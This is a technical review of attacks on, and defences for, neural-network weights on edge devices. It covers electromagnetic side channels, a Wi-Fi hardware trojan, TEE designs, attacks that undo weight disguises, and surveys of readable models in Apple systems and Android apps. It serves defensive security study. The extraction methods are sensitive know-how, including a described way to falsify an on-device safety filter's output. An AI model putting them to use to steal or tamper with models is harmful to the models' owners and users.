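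Saving the traces would take much longer. BarraCUDA's traces of the first layer each covered about 40 microseconds, so traces of the larger network would be 500 times as long. At the same recording speed, ten days would become 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. Faster equipment, or equipment that saves only the useful part of each trace, could shorten this considerably.

The estimate assumes that deep layers are as easy to attack as the first two and that mistakes don't spread. The simulations contradict this. Going from 8 layers to 11 quadrupled the number of traces needed. If that rate continued, attacking a 21-layer network would take about 2 million traces even without noise, and a language model with a billion weights has many more layers. Two results are too few for a reliable forecast, but they suggest that the estimate is far too low.

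An attacker usually has easier options, such as recording an unencrypted memory bus, attacking the key that decrypts the weights, or training a functional copy. Measuring the weights makes the most sense when the network is small or the attacker needs only a few weights.

Recovering only part of a model can also help an attacker train a copy. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers their attack had recovered and retrained the rest. The more layers they kept, the less training data they needed to come close to the original's accuracy. Inputs designed to fool the copy also fooled the original more often.

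### Results on language models

None of these attacks has recovered a complete language model, but *Kraken* suggests that an attacker may not need to. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. An attacker can download the public model and has to extract only the additional weights. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, LoRA might typically add about 33,000 weights, compared with 4.2 million in the full matrix. At BarraCUDA's speed, one computer would take about four and a half months to analyse the added weights.

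*Kraken* also includes an exploratory test on Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion weights, running on a desktop graphics card. The researchers placed an antenna up to a metre from the card, with a sheet of glass between them. With 300,000 traces, they could detect statistically whether one chosen weight was fixed or changing. Detecting that a weight affects the signal is much easier than finding its value. They calculated that finding one weight could require testing up to 2^44 possibilities, and the attacker would have to hold part of the calculation constant. They concede that this may not be practical in a language model.

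Emissions from a device running a model can also reveal what its user is doing. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5 and recorded the magnetic field while the model chose each word. In 97% of cases, they could tell which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had produced. A second method also worked on words they hadn't practised on, placing the right word among the 100 most likely candidates, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000, in 67% of cases. They also reconstructed the general meaning of users' prompts.

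This attack doesn't extract weights. The second method requires some of them, because it uses the model's published vocabulary matrix to turn measurements into words. The attacker has to measure while the victim is using the device, so a hidden probe suits the attack better than stealing the device. The experiment made the measurements easier by fixing the processor's speed and using an electrical signal from the board to time them.

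### Countermeasures and their cost

Masking hides the values that the attacker is trying to predict. Before multiplying an input x by a weight w, the chip picks a random number r and splits x into x − r and r. It multiplies the two parts separately:

w·(x − r) + w·r = w·x

If the weight is 5, the input is 3 and r is 10, the chip splits the input into −7 and 10 and multiplies each by 5. This gives −35 and 50, which add up to 15. The attacker knows the input but not r, which changes every time, so he can't predict either product. The chip must keep the parts separate through the whole network. This is easy for multiplication and addition but hard for activation functions such as ReLU, which depend on whether the complete sum is positive.

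In 2020 Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu built a masked network with one-bit weights on a programmable chip. Masking made it 2.8 times slower and 2.3 times larger. A later version by the same researchers, which masked the entire network, was only 3.5% slower but took up 5.9 times the area. These figures come from very small networks and don't show how much masking would slow down or enlarge a commercial accelerator. An attacker can also combine the emissions of both parts of a masked value, but needs many more traces to do so. *Kraken* took its method of combining emissions from such attacks.

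Shuffling makes the chip perform its multiplications in random order. If the calculation with a given weight can happen at any of n moments, the correlation at each moment falls to about 1/n. The number of traces an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so it grows by a factor of about n², or 81 for nine weights. An attacker who adds up the emissions from all nine moments can reduce that factor to about nine. Accelerators get much of their speed from a fixed order of operations, so shuffling may slow them down.

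Noise also raises the number of traces an attacker needs. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, attacking the small classifier took 5,000 traces without noise, about 200,000 with a little noise and about 400,000 when they doubled that noise. A metal shield weakens the signal outside the device, but someone who has captured the device can remove the shield.

Horvath and colleagues list all these measures in *BarraCUDA* but don't test them. They also propose one with less overhead for 16-bit floating-point networks. A neuron usually adds a constant, called the bias, at the end of its sum. If the chip started with the bias instead, the attacker would have to guess it together with the first weight, which raises the number of possibilities from 2^16 to 2^32. This measure doesn't work on the 8-bit networks they tested, because the bias is in a different number format from the running sum.

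### Leaking weights through altered hardware

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to get weights out of a chip. A hidden circuit reads them from on-chip memory and slightly alters the signal at the start of each Wi-Fi transmission to send one byte. Anyone within Wi-Fi range can collect the bytes while the device works normally. The largest of the four test models took less than two hours to leak over a fast, stable connection. A billion 8-bit weights would require a billion transmissions, or about 12 days at 1,000 per second.

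The circuit increased the logic used by the Wi-Fi design by only about 1%, which would make it hard to find. The prototype tested only the radio part of the attack, because it had no AI accelerator and the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The circuit must be added before the chip is made, so the attacker must be the chip's designer or manufacturer, or have help from one. Someone who captures a device without the circuit can't use this method.

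## Running a protected model on an exposed device

Researchers have proposed four main ways to hide a model's weights while it runs: running the whole model in a TEE, running only a sensitive part of it there, disguising the weights before an ordinary accelerator uses them, or keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the accelerator's own chip. Most published designs aim to stop an attacker who controls the operating system, so a designer needs to assess separately how well they protect the weights after a device is captured.

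### The whole model in the TEE

TZ-LLM, which Wang and colleagues built on an Orange Pi single-board computer, runs a complete language model in TrustZone's secure world. The main difficulty is memory. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needs 8.4 GB to answer a question, and phones have at most 24 GB. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for ordinary apps. Allocating it for each question instead requires one continuous block, because TrustZone can protect only eight continuous regions, so the operating system must first move other programs' data out of the way. Moving that data, reading the model from storage, decrypting it and starting the software together add 11.6 seconds before the first word of the answer.

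Wang and colleagues hide much of the delay by overlapping these steps. A model always uses its weights in the same order, so their system loads and decrypts later layers while the chip computes earlier ones.

Speed also depends on the neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator that the normal world usually controls. The model took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) on the main processor alone, and the NPU was 12.5 times faster. Moving the whole NPU driver into the secure world would have added about 60,000 lines of code there, and a flaw in any of them might expose the weights. Wang and colleagues left most of the driver in the normal world and wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that takes control of the NPU only for protected jobs.

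Compared with a normal-world system that used the same overlapping method, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first word and generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly, depending on the model and the test. These slowdowns are modest for a system that keeps an entire language model away from the operating system.

Small models are easier to fit in the secure world. Vandenberghe and colleagues ran image classifiers there on a Jetson AGX Orin. They compiled the models to WebAssembly, a portable program format, so developers didn't have to rewrite them for the secure world. They report 6% extra inference time, and a 22% overhead compared with an application ported by hand. Their system uses only the main processor, and its secure operating system can't split a program into parallel threads, so the results don't show how a large model would perform.

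### Only a sensitive part in the TEE

Some designs avoid the memory problem by protecting only certain layers. DarkneTZ, for example, runs a network's last layers in the TEE and the others outside it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amulet* that this leaves the layers outside the TEE completely unprotected.

NNSplitter instead changes a few important weights throughout the network, which ruins its accuracy, and keeps the corrections in the TEE. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) reports that NNSplitter alters only 0.002% of the weights. A network's original weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and the replacements show up as clusters on it, so an attacker can find the altered weights and retrain only those.

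To avoid exposing valuable weights, TEESlice adds small private parts to a public network and runs only the public network outside the TEE. The developer has to change and retrain the model, which can affect its accuracy. In tests by Mao and colleagues on images of 100 kinds of object, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 classifier fell from 74.7% to 71.5%, while that of AlexNet, an older classifier, rose from 55.6% to 60.1%.

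### Disguising the weights

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying a matrix of weights W by a list of inputs x. A TEE can leave this work to an untrusted accelerator if it gives the accelerator a disguised matrix and knows how to correct the answer. A simple disguise is

W′ = PWD

where D secretly scales each column of W and P secretly reorders the rows. To calculate Wx, the TEE sends the accelerator D⁻¹x, which means that it divides each input by the scale of the matching column. The accelerator then calculates

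W′D⁻¹x = PWDD⁻¹x = PWx

The scaling cancels out, and the TEE only has to put the results back in order.

Suppose W has the rows (4, 1) and (2, 3), D multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, and P swaps the rows. The disguised matrix W′ then has the rows (4, 15) and (8, 5). For the input (6, 10), the TEE sends (3, 2). The accelerator calculates 4 × 3 + 15 × 2 = 42 and 8 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 34. The TEE swaps the results to get 34 and 42, which is what W gives for (6, 10).

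The TEE did two divisions and a swap, while the accelerator did four multiplications. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, the TEE does 2,048 divisions and the accelerator does about 4.2 million multiplications.

### How a public model reveals the disguise

A developer who adapts a public base model usually changes most of its weights only slightly. An attacker can download the same base model and compare it with the disguised weights.

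Suppose the matching public matrix W₀ in the example has rows (4.2, 0.9) and (1.9, 3.3). Swapping rows doesn't change column sums, so the attacker starts with those. The columns of W′ add up to 12 and 20, and those of W₀ to 6.1 and 4.2. Dividing each W′ sum by the corresponding W₀ sum gives estimated scales of 1.97 and 4.76, close to the true values of 2 and 5. The attacker then divides the columns of W′ by these estimates and matches each resulting row to the most similar public row.

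| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Secret original W | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Disguised matrix W′ | 4, 15 | 8, 5 |
| Public matrix W₀ | 4.2, 0.9 | 1.9, 3.3 |
| W′ after division by the estimated scales | 2.03, 3.15 | 4.07, 1.05 |
| Attacker's result, after swapping the rows | 4.07, 1.05 | 2.03, 3.15 |

The result is closer to the secret matrix than the public matrix was. Each column is still off by a single scale factor, which the attacker can correct by training the model briefly. Real weights include negative numbers, so the attacker would add up their absolute values instead.

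The attacker matches one row at a time, so the enormous number of possible row orders in a large matrix doesn't help the defender. Matching 768 rows takes at most about 590,000 comparisons.

Published attacks work on the same principle. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes an attack on ShadowNet, a scheme that adds random noise to the filters of an image network, scales them and changes their order. The noise varies far more than the weights do, and the attack uses this difference to remove the noise. To restore the order, it compares each recovered filter with every filter in the same layer of a public model and gives it the position of the closest match. Finally, it trains the recovered model on answers from the protected one.

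In 2025 *Game of Arrows* presented ArrowMatch, a similar attack on language models. It targets schemes that reorder or scale the columns of a matrix. Both changes preserve the ratios between the numbers in a column, so the column, as a vector, still points in the same direction. ArrowMatch looks for the public column whose direction is closest.

If a developer trains a model from scratch and never publishes it or any related model, the attacker has nothing to compare it with. But training a language model from scratch costs far more than adapting a public one.

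### Random masks that repeat

An attacker without a public model may be able to recover the scales from the inputs. If he knows x and sees D⁻¹x, he can divide one by the other. Some schemes therefore add random noise m to the input before sending it to the accelerator. The result then contains an unwanted term, W′m, which the TEE must subtract. Calculating W′m for new noise takes as much work as the original multiplication, so the TEE would gain nothing by using the accelerator.

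A common shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors in advance, store the result of multiplying each by W′, and combine them in new random proportions each time. With two stored vectors, m₁ and m₂, the noise is

m = a·m₁ + b·m₂

The numbers a and b are new each time, but m always lies in the same plane, so the noise covers only two of the thousands of dimensions in a language model's layer.

In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed that an attacker who records enough masked inputs can work out which dimensions contain the noise, and from this recover the secret order of the weights. They applied the attack to the design of TransLinkGuard, a scheme for language models, and recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack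 needs no public base model and works even if the TEE has no flaws.

The same flaw affects how the Soter scheme checks the accelerator's results. The TEE mixes the real inputs with test inputs whose correct answers it can compute with little work. It makes the tests by combining ten stored vectors. Saini and colleagues found that an attacker can recognise the tests, leave their results intact and falsify the others. An attacker could therefore change the output of an on-device safety component, such as a filter, without learning its weights.

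### Stronger disguises

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column before scaling and shuffling, so the columns no longer point in their original directions. The TEE regularly changes these secrets so that an attacker can't keep collecting information about the same ones.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the secret vectors used to mask a model's weights can help an attacker. The paper's attack, Collapse, compares at least four masked versions of the same layer, which have different secret vectors but the same underlying weights. If a mask uses two secret vectors and each column has 768 numbers, the mask affects only two of 768 dimensions. Comparing the versions reveals those dimensions, so the attacker can remove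 the mask. The attacker then matches the columns to a public model and trains the result on no more than 1% of the original amount of training data.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and on five published schemes, including ArrowCloak, TransLinkGuard and NNSplitter. An attacker who trained the public model on the same small amount of data, without using the disguised weights, reached an average accuracy of 62.5%. Collapse raised the average to between 90.3% and 90.6%, close to the 91.1% reached with the unprotected weights. The schemes therefore did almost nothing to stop an attacker from making a working copy. The figures come from single runs, but a gap of about 28 points is too large for that to matter much.

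Zhou and colleagues then proposed a stronger disguise that mixes each column with another and also mixes the rows. Collapse reached only 62.2% on average against it, about the same as an attack that ignores the disguised weights. However, they did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise, and they don't claim that the disguise is secure in general. Results also varied between tests, and in one the copy was 31% more accurate than the copy made without the disguised weights.

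The design took 903 milliseconds to run one of the 12 blocks of BERT, a language model, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923. The graphics processor used only about 5 of those milliseconds. Nearly all the rest went on moving data into and out of the TEE and on adding and removing the disguise. The prototype was written in Python and not built for speed, but the figures show how much returning to the TEE after every layer can slow a design down.

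#### MirageNet

MirageNet disguises image networks by splitting their filters. It subtracts a combination of random filters from each original filter, then gives the accelerator the remainders, the random filters and some decoys. The accelerator applies them all to the image, and the TEE combines the right results. In a simplified case, a weight of 7 becomes 2, and the TEE adds back 5 times the input.

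Zheng, Li and Ding report that the attacks they tried did no better than random guessing. However, their published algorithm subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer. Subtracting one disguised filter from another therefore cancels that combination and leaves the difference between the two original filters, with their channels still in a secret order. An attacker with a similar public model might be able to use these differences, but this attack has not been demonstrated.

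According to the abstract, MirageNet reduces overhead by 16% compared with similar schemes. A note beside the number, apparently left from a draft, reads "replace with the concrete value or percentage", so the figure is not a reliable measurement.

#### Amulet and its claim of secrecy

Amulet tries to avoid both the weakness of simple disguises and the repeated trips to the TEE. It replaces reordering and scaling with random matrices A and B that mix all the numbers together:

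W′ = BWA⁻¹

The accelerator receives Ax instead of x and calculates BWx. The next layer's weights are disguised to accept an input mixed by B, so the accelerator can continue without the TEE removing the mask. The TEE only has to disguise the first input and recover the final answer.

Activation functions such as ReLU complicate this, because setting negative numbers to zero gives the wrong result when the numbers are mixtures. Before each ReLU, Amulet turns the mixture into a shuffled list and multiplies each value by several random numbers to hide its size. Afterwards, it restores the mixture.

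Mao and colleagues built Amulet on a laptop with an Intel processor that supports SGX and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super graphics processor. They tested 12 models, from small image classifiers to GPT-2 XL, a language model. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as it did without protection on the same graphics processor, but was eight to nine times faster than running everything in the TEE. Classification accuracy did not change. The disguised version of the largest image classifier took up 677 MB, compared with 223 MB for the original.

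These times exclude preparing the new random masks that Amulet needs for every inference, which took 6 milliseconds for ResNet-18 and 723 milliseconds for the smallest GPT-2. Mao and colleagues suggest preparing masks while the device is idle. That may suit occasional classification, but a language model runs once for each token it generates. If each run needs new masks, even a small model could generate only one to two tokens per second once the masks prepared in advance ran out.

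Mao and colleagues claim information-theoretic secrecy, meaning that even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the weights from the disguised model. They give proofs for each type of layer, but the published formulas don't fully support the claim. To apply ReLU, the accelerator must detect which numbers are negative. Amulet multiplies them only by positive random numbers, so an attacker can count the negative values in a layer's input, although they claim to prove that the attacker learns nothing about that input.

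The disguised weights of a language model's attention blocks, which relate words to one another, also leak information. If an attacker multiplies two of a block's disguised matrices together, the mask between them cancels, leaving N⁻¹MN, where M is the product of the original matrices and N is the remaining mask. For any N, this has the same trace (the sum of the numbers on the diagonal) as M, so the attacker learns the exact trace of M. Neither leak amounts to weight extraction, but both contradict a claim of zero leakage, and an attacker with a public base model may be able to do more with them.

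### Decrypting inside the accelerator

Naskar's Tessera decrypts weights on their way into the accelerator. Its circuit uses AES in counter mode, which calculates a string of random-looking bits from the key and the memory address. Combining these bits with the ciphertext gives the weights. The circuit receives the address as soon as the accelerator requests data, so it can calculate the bits while the memory is still responding.

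The circuit exists only as a design, so Naskar measured how long existing processors take to do each step in software. Calculating the bits for a 64-byte block took 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds on three computers, and fetching data from memory took 38.7 to 71.6 nanoseconds. Decryption delayed fewer than 0.1% of the 100,000 requests in a simulation. Naskar projects from figures like these that Tessera would reach 98.4% of the memory's maximum speed.

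The measurements show that decryption need not delay a single request, but they are less informative about a continuous stream. At 16.8 nanoseconds per block, a circuit that finished each block before starting the next could decrypt only about 3.8 GB per second, less than half of the 8-billion-parameter model. The projection therefore depends on a circuit that works on many blocks at once. Such circuits exist, but including enough of them takes up space on the chip.

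Naskar also reports that Tessera needs up to 32 times less memory traffic than encryption that works on whole 4 KB pages, and gives Intel's and AMD's memory encryption as examples of this. Those systems encrypt in 16-byte blocks and don't have to fetch a whole page to read a small piece of data, so the comparison overstates Tessera's advantage.

### What each design leaves to a captor

| Work | Built or simulated | Reported cost | What the threat model leaves out |
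|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Built on an Orange Pi | First word 5% to 28% later, text 1% to 5% slower | Physical attacks on memory, side channels |
| Vandenberghe and colleagues | Built on a Jetson AGX Orin | 6% extra inference time | Side channels, fault injection, opening the hardware |
| Zhou and colleagues | Prototype with SGX and a graphics processor | 903 milliseconds per BERT block | Side channels and similar attacks on the TEE |
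| Mao and colleagues | Built on a laptop | 2.8 to 4.8 times the unprotected time, plus preparation | Any access to the TEE's memory |
| Zheng and colleagues | Built, according to the paper | No reliable figure | Any attack on the TEE |
| Naskar | Measurements on existing processors and simulation | Projected 1.6% loss of memory speed | Side channels, fault injection, opening the chip |

None of these results shows that the weights are safe after an attacker captures the device. With TZ-LLM, the weights are unencrypted in the memory chips while the model runs, so someone who can record the memory bus can read them without getting past TrustZone.

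Disguised weights hold up better against an attacker who records the bus or measures the accelerator's emissions, as in BarraCUDA, because he gets only the disguised version. He would instead have to attack the TEE, which holds the secret orders, scales or masks. On a phone with TrustZone, these secrets may also be in unencrypted memory unless the designer keeps them on the processor chip.

In Amulet, the complete model also passes through the TEE when the device is set up, and the provider sends the decryption key only after checking an attestation. An attacker who can forge attestations, as in TEE.fail, could request the key. Mao and colleagues used a laptop with an older form of Intel SGX, since discontinued, which has stronger memory encryption than the newer form.

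Tessera is the only design in the table that is meant to withstand an attacker who reads the memory chips or records the bus. But the accelerator would still multiply the real weights, so its emissions could reveal them. Each model also has a single encryption key, which the developer wraps separately for every device. An attacker who extracts one device's private key can therefore unwrap the key that protects the model on every device.

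CloakLM, a system for data centres, scatters a model's weights across a graphics processor's memory so that someone who copies the memory finds disordered pieces. The software that runs the model keeps the map of where the pieces are. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) describe their goal in *CLOAKLM* as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The design assumes that the host computer can be trusted, but on a captured device the attacker may control the host and can look for the map there.

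### A sealed module for the weights

A more ambitious idea is to put the weights, the accelerator and the keys behind a single physical barrier. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this a secure weight module. It would store a model and do all its computing inside a tamper-resistant case, with a few fixed commands for sending in questions and receiving answers. It would run no general-purpose software, so an attacker would have no operating system or drivers to exploit. Sensors would detect attempts to open the case and trigger zeroization, the erasure of the module's secrets.

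The module ranks eighth in importance in the agenda, which Irregular, RAND and other organisations published in July 2026, but it is not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. After interviews with experts, 14 people from industry, government and civil society discussed and scored the proposals at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be to carry out. The ranking therefore reflects the views of a small group. The module's technical plan comes from the specialists who wrote its chapter separately.

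Some authors have a financial interest in the agenda. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies. Lahav and Nevo co-founded Irregular and own part of it, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure says that the two companies could benefit from recommendations on testing, auditing, standards, public-private investment and the control of agents, but does not list the weight module. RAND had people without such interests review the agenda after reading the disclosure.

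Gekker and colleagues say the module is several years from production. Existing hardware for guarding keys contains fairly simple circuits, whereas this module would need a powerful AI accelerator. It would also have to resist side-channel attacks by well-funded states. They cite estimates that developing that level of tamper resistance would take 18 months to four years, and they suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%. An attacker could still train a functional copy of the model on the module's answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest limiting the answers' detail or adding noise to them.

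The module was designed for the most valuable models and the most sensitive uses, and its designers give no size, power consumption or price. Whether the module could fit in an edge device depends mainly on the model's size. Naskar lists 4 MB of on-chip memory for the accelerator in a Jetson AGX Orin. A camera's image classifier with 3.5 million 8-bit weights needs 3.5 MB, so a single chip could in principle hold the whole model. The 8-billion-parameter language model needs about 2,000 times the accelerator's on-chip memory, so its module would have to enclose separate memory chips and the connections to them.

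Heat limits the larger version further. All the power that the accelerator and memory use turns into heat inside the case, and the layers that detect drilling or cutting cover the surfaces a designer would use for cooling. A car or large robot has room for a bulky module and a heatsink, but a phone or doorbell camera has very little. The sensors also need power when the device is switched off, or a thief could open the module without triggering them. A small battery could supply it, but once the battery ran out, the module would have to either erase its keys or stop detecting attacks.

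The cost is harder to justify outside a data centre. A company could protect an expensive model with a limited number of modules in a guarded building. A camera maker would need a module in every camera, and anyone could buy several cameras to practise on. Since every module would hold the same weights, an attacker would only have to open one.

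## Surveys of the models inside phones and apps

Sealed modules for weights are years from production, but phones and apps already contain many models. Researchers have counted the ones that anyone can read without breaking any protection.

### Apple's built-in models

Apple's operating systems use small built-in models to filter text messages, predict when a battery should finish charging and analyse photos. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles. Of these, 644 came from six system images for iPhones, iPads, Apple TVs and Macs, 463 from a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, and 30 from a real iPhone X. Many are duplicates, because Apple ships the same model on several platforms. The virtual iPhone alone held 320 model files.

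The researchers found unencrypted weights in 368 of the 1,137 items, or 32%. Some file formats label the weights, so they are easy to recognise. For compiled models, the researchers sampled up to 64 KB of each weight file and read the bytes as 32-bit floating-point numbers. They counted a file as readable if at least 95% of the numbers were finite and their standard deviation was below a million. Encrypted data looks random, and about 42% of random 32-bit patterns represent numbers with a magnitude above a million, so an encrypted file should fail this test.

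A sample in which every number is the same, such as a run of zeros, also passes, although it gives little information about the rest of the file. Agyemang and colleagues admit that they counted 43 of the 281 readable weight files as readable only because of such samples. These files hold 192 of the 370 MB of readable data. A stricter test leaves 238 files with 177 MB, which cuts the number of files by 15% and the amount of data by about half.

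The other 68% of the items may be unprotected. The test for compiled models looks mainly for one number format, but 262 items declare more compact formats, which are just as easy to read for anyone who knows them. The researchers found no encryption in any type of weight file that their software recognised. They call 368 a lower bound, but that holds only if the 43 doubtful files are readable.

They also converted 155 compiled models into a form that runs on an ordinary Mac with Apple's public tools. Some settings were readable too. For example, a file that came with the American English message filter listed 0.85 as the score above which the filter treats a message as promotional.

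### Changing a built-in model

Apple seals the part of storage that holds the operating system with a signature, which the device checks when it starts. Agyemang and colleagues observed no further check when a program loads a model. On the virtual iPhone they had jailbroken, they suspended the seal and changed four weights (16 bytes) in a model that decides whether to group events or show the most recent one. The model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth became a tie. Restarting the device restored the seal and the original answers.

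The experiment doesn't show that a thief could do the same to an ordinary iPhone. Even an attacker with full administrator rights needs a jailbreak to defeat the seal and change these files. The researchers also called the model directly and did not observe a system service acting on a false answer. They recommend checking a hash of each model file when it loads. That would have caught their edits, but an attacker who controls the start-up software could remove the check.

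Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports. One was about a hand-gesture model that crashes any program that loads it, and the others were about internal build codes and a storage path left in the files. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because it judged that none crossed a security boundary. The researchers did not report the readable weights or the missing integrity check, so Apple's replies don't show what it thinks of either.

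### Android apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) is an older survey of models that developers put in their own apps. It covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and 1,468 of them contained models. In 602 of those apps, or 41%, the models were unencrypted, so anyone could copy them by downloading and unpacking the app.

Sun and colleagues identified encrypted models by measuring entropy, which shows how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values. Encrypted files score very close to the maximum of 8, while most unencrypted models scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, the average for a sample of encrypted files. Some encrypted files must score below that average, so the survey may slightly overstate the number of unprotected models.

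Counting model files instead of apps also changes the result. Many apps contain several models, and 4,254 of the 6,522 model files (65%) were unencrypted, although the paper gives the figure as 77%. Of the Google Play apps with models, 26% encrypted them, compared with 66% in the larger Chinese store. One reason may be that many Chinese apps used models bought from SenseTime, which sells face-recognition software. SenseTime and some other suppliers offered encryption for their models, and more than 79% of the apps using SenseTime's software had protected models.

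### Recovering encrypted models

Encryption in storage failed to keep many of these models secret. Sun and colleagues selected 82 apps with encrypted models, ran them on their own phones and looked for the decrypted models in memory. They got the model to run in 29 apps and recovered it from 18 of those, or 62%, though the paper reports 66%. In most of the other 53 apps the model never ran, often because the app required a local phone number or bank account, so those failures don't show how well the encryption worked.

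Most of the recovered models were still intact in memory that the app was about to release. Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One lending app encrypted each model, packed the encrypted models into a single file and encrypted that file too, but it still had to decrypt the models to run them.

Developers also shared models, so extracting one could expose many apps. One encrypted model, used to check that a camera sees a live person, appeared in 81 apps. Sun and colleagues calculate that the models they recovered from 18 apps were used, with the same protection, in 347 apps.

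Four years later, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeated both parts of this work in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*. They collected about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. Just under half of all the models were unencrypted, but only a third of the distinct models were, because developers reused unprotected models more often.

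Their attempt to recover encrypted models was less successful. They chose ten at random from the 27 that suited the original software and recovered no complete, useful model. Some apps resisted the analysis software, some never ran the model and others required registration. The software also could not reliably find where a model began and ended in memory. The test shows that recovering models from memory takes work on each app, whereas copying unencrypted files can be automated. It was a small test of an ageing tool, so it doesn't show that encryption had improved.

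| Survey | What was counted | Share unencrypted | Recovery from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 Android apps with models | 41% | 18 of the 29 apps whose models ran |
| Sun and colleagues | 6,522 model files in those apps | 65% | Not counted by file |
| Nayan and colleagues | 16,500 models in Android apps | 49% | None complete in a test of ten |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 3,000 different models | 34% | The same test |
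| Agyemang and colleagues | 1,137 items from Apple systems | 32%, with doubtful samples included | Not part of the survey |

The percentages don't form a trend because the surveys used different apps and tests, and the Apple figure covers models chosen by a single company.

Nayan and colleagues point out that an attacker who has a model file must still find out what input the model expects and what its outputs mean in order to use it. However, Sun and colleagues found directly usable models in more than 81% of the apps they studied. A later tool, DeMistify, automates more of the work by extracting a model together with the parts of the app that use it. It successfully ran 82.73% of the models, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025). *NeuroDeX* itself recovers models that developers have compiled into programs.

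### Why makers leave weights readable

Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds, so decrypting a small model takes too little time to explain why so many developers don't encrypt theirs. Decryption time matters more for a language model with gigabytes of weights, as the work on TZ-LLM showed.

Encrypting a model can also increase memory use. The operating system can load parts of an unencrypted model file as the program needs them and drop them when memory runs short, because it can read them from storage again. A decrypted copy has to stay in memory, or the model has to be decrypted again for the next use.

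Protecting the model while it runs is harder. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, 54% of the apps with models used the phone's graphics processor, which a program in a TEE could not easily use at the time. TZ-LLM works around this with a driver in the secure world, but app developers can't install one on customers' phones.

Nayan and colleagues suggest that developers leave models unencrypted because most available tools work with only one company's products or one machine-learning framework. The few research tools for encrypting models mainly supported TensorFlow, but only about 7% of the models Nayan and colleagues collected were pure TensorFlow.

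They also tried ShadowNet, one of the schemes that disguise weights before an accelerator uses them. They had to prepare the model in a particular format, divide it according to a set of rules, generate weights for the protected part and write two programs to run it. They reproduced the published results with the models from the original paper but could not test any from real apps. They could reproduce eight of the 25 published attacks they list, and many of the others had no public code.

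Researchers have continued to design defences despite this gap. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences were meant to prevent model theft, while about a quarter of the attacks were attempts to steal models.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models they had obtained, including Google, Facebook and Tencent, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not considered the consequences. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models. One of these was waiting for suitable hardware, and the other assumed that some users would eventually get at the model's data but wouldn't be able to put it to practical use. The fifth, whose encrypted models had been recovered, said it was working on better protection. Five replies are too few to show what the industry thinks, but at least two of these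 companies had not deliberately chosen to leave their models readable.

### Models that may not be worth protecting

A maker can reasonably decide that a model isn't worth protecting. In *How Should you Protect your Machine Learning Models and IP?*, Warden (2022) draws on his experience of putting models on edge devices to recommend treating a released model file like a compiled program, which lets others inspect the finished product. He says that people who haven't built features with such models may expect the file to make those features easy for a competitor to copy. By the comparison with a compiled program, a competitor who has the file still lacks the training data and methods needed to improve the model.

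The argument is convincing for many of Apple's models. The model that Agyemang and colleagues altered with a 16-byte edit has a weight file of only 208 bytes, so a competitor would gain almost nothing from it. Readable files also let outsiders examine how a model behaves, which made this survey possible.

Someone who can read a model used to decide whom to trust can search for inputs that fool it, even if the file would be worthless to a competitor. Sun and colleagues found that 872 apps, or 59% of those with models, had one for checking that a user is a live person, and that more than 100 apps used on-device models for banking or loans.

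An owner who accepts that people will copy a model can also try to recognise the copies. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes marking models already on devices with a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the owner. A watermark might help in a dispute with a competitor, but it doesn't stop anyone from studying the model.

### Profits from theft and protection against capture

These surveys measure how easily someone could take a model, but provide much less evidence on whether anyone profits from doing so. Sun and colleagues estimated that stealing a face-recognition model could save a competitor $772,040 in development costs, of which $725,000 is the assumed salary of five engineers for a year. This is an estimate of what a model costs to build, and no thief is known to have saved that amount.

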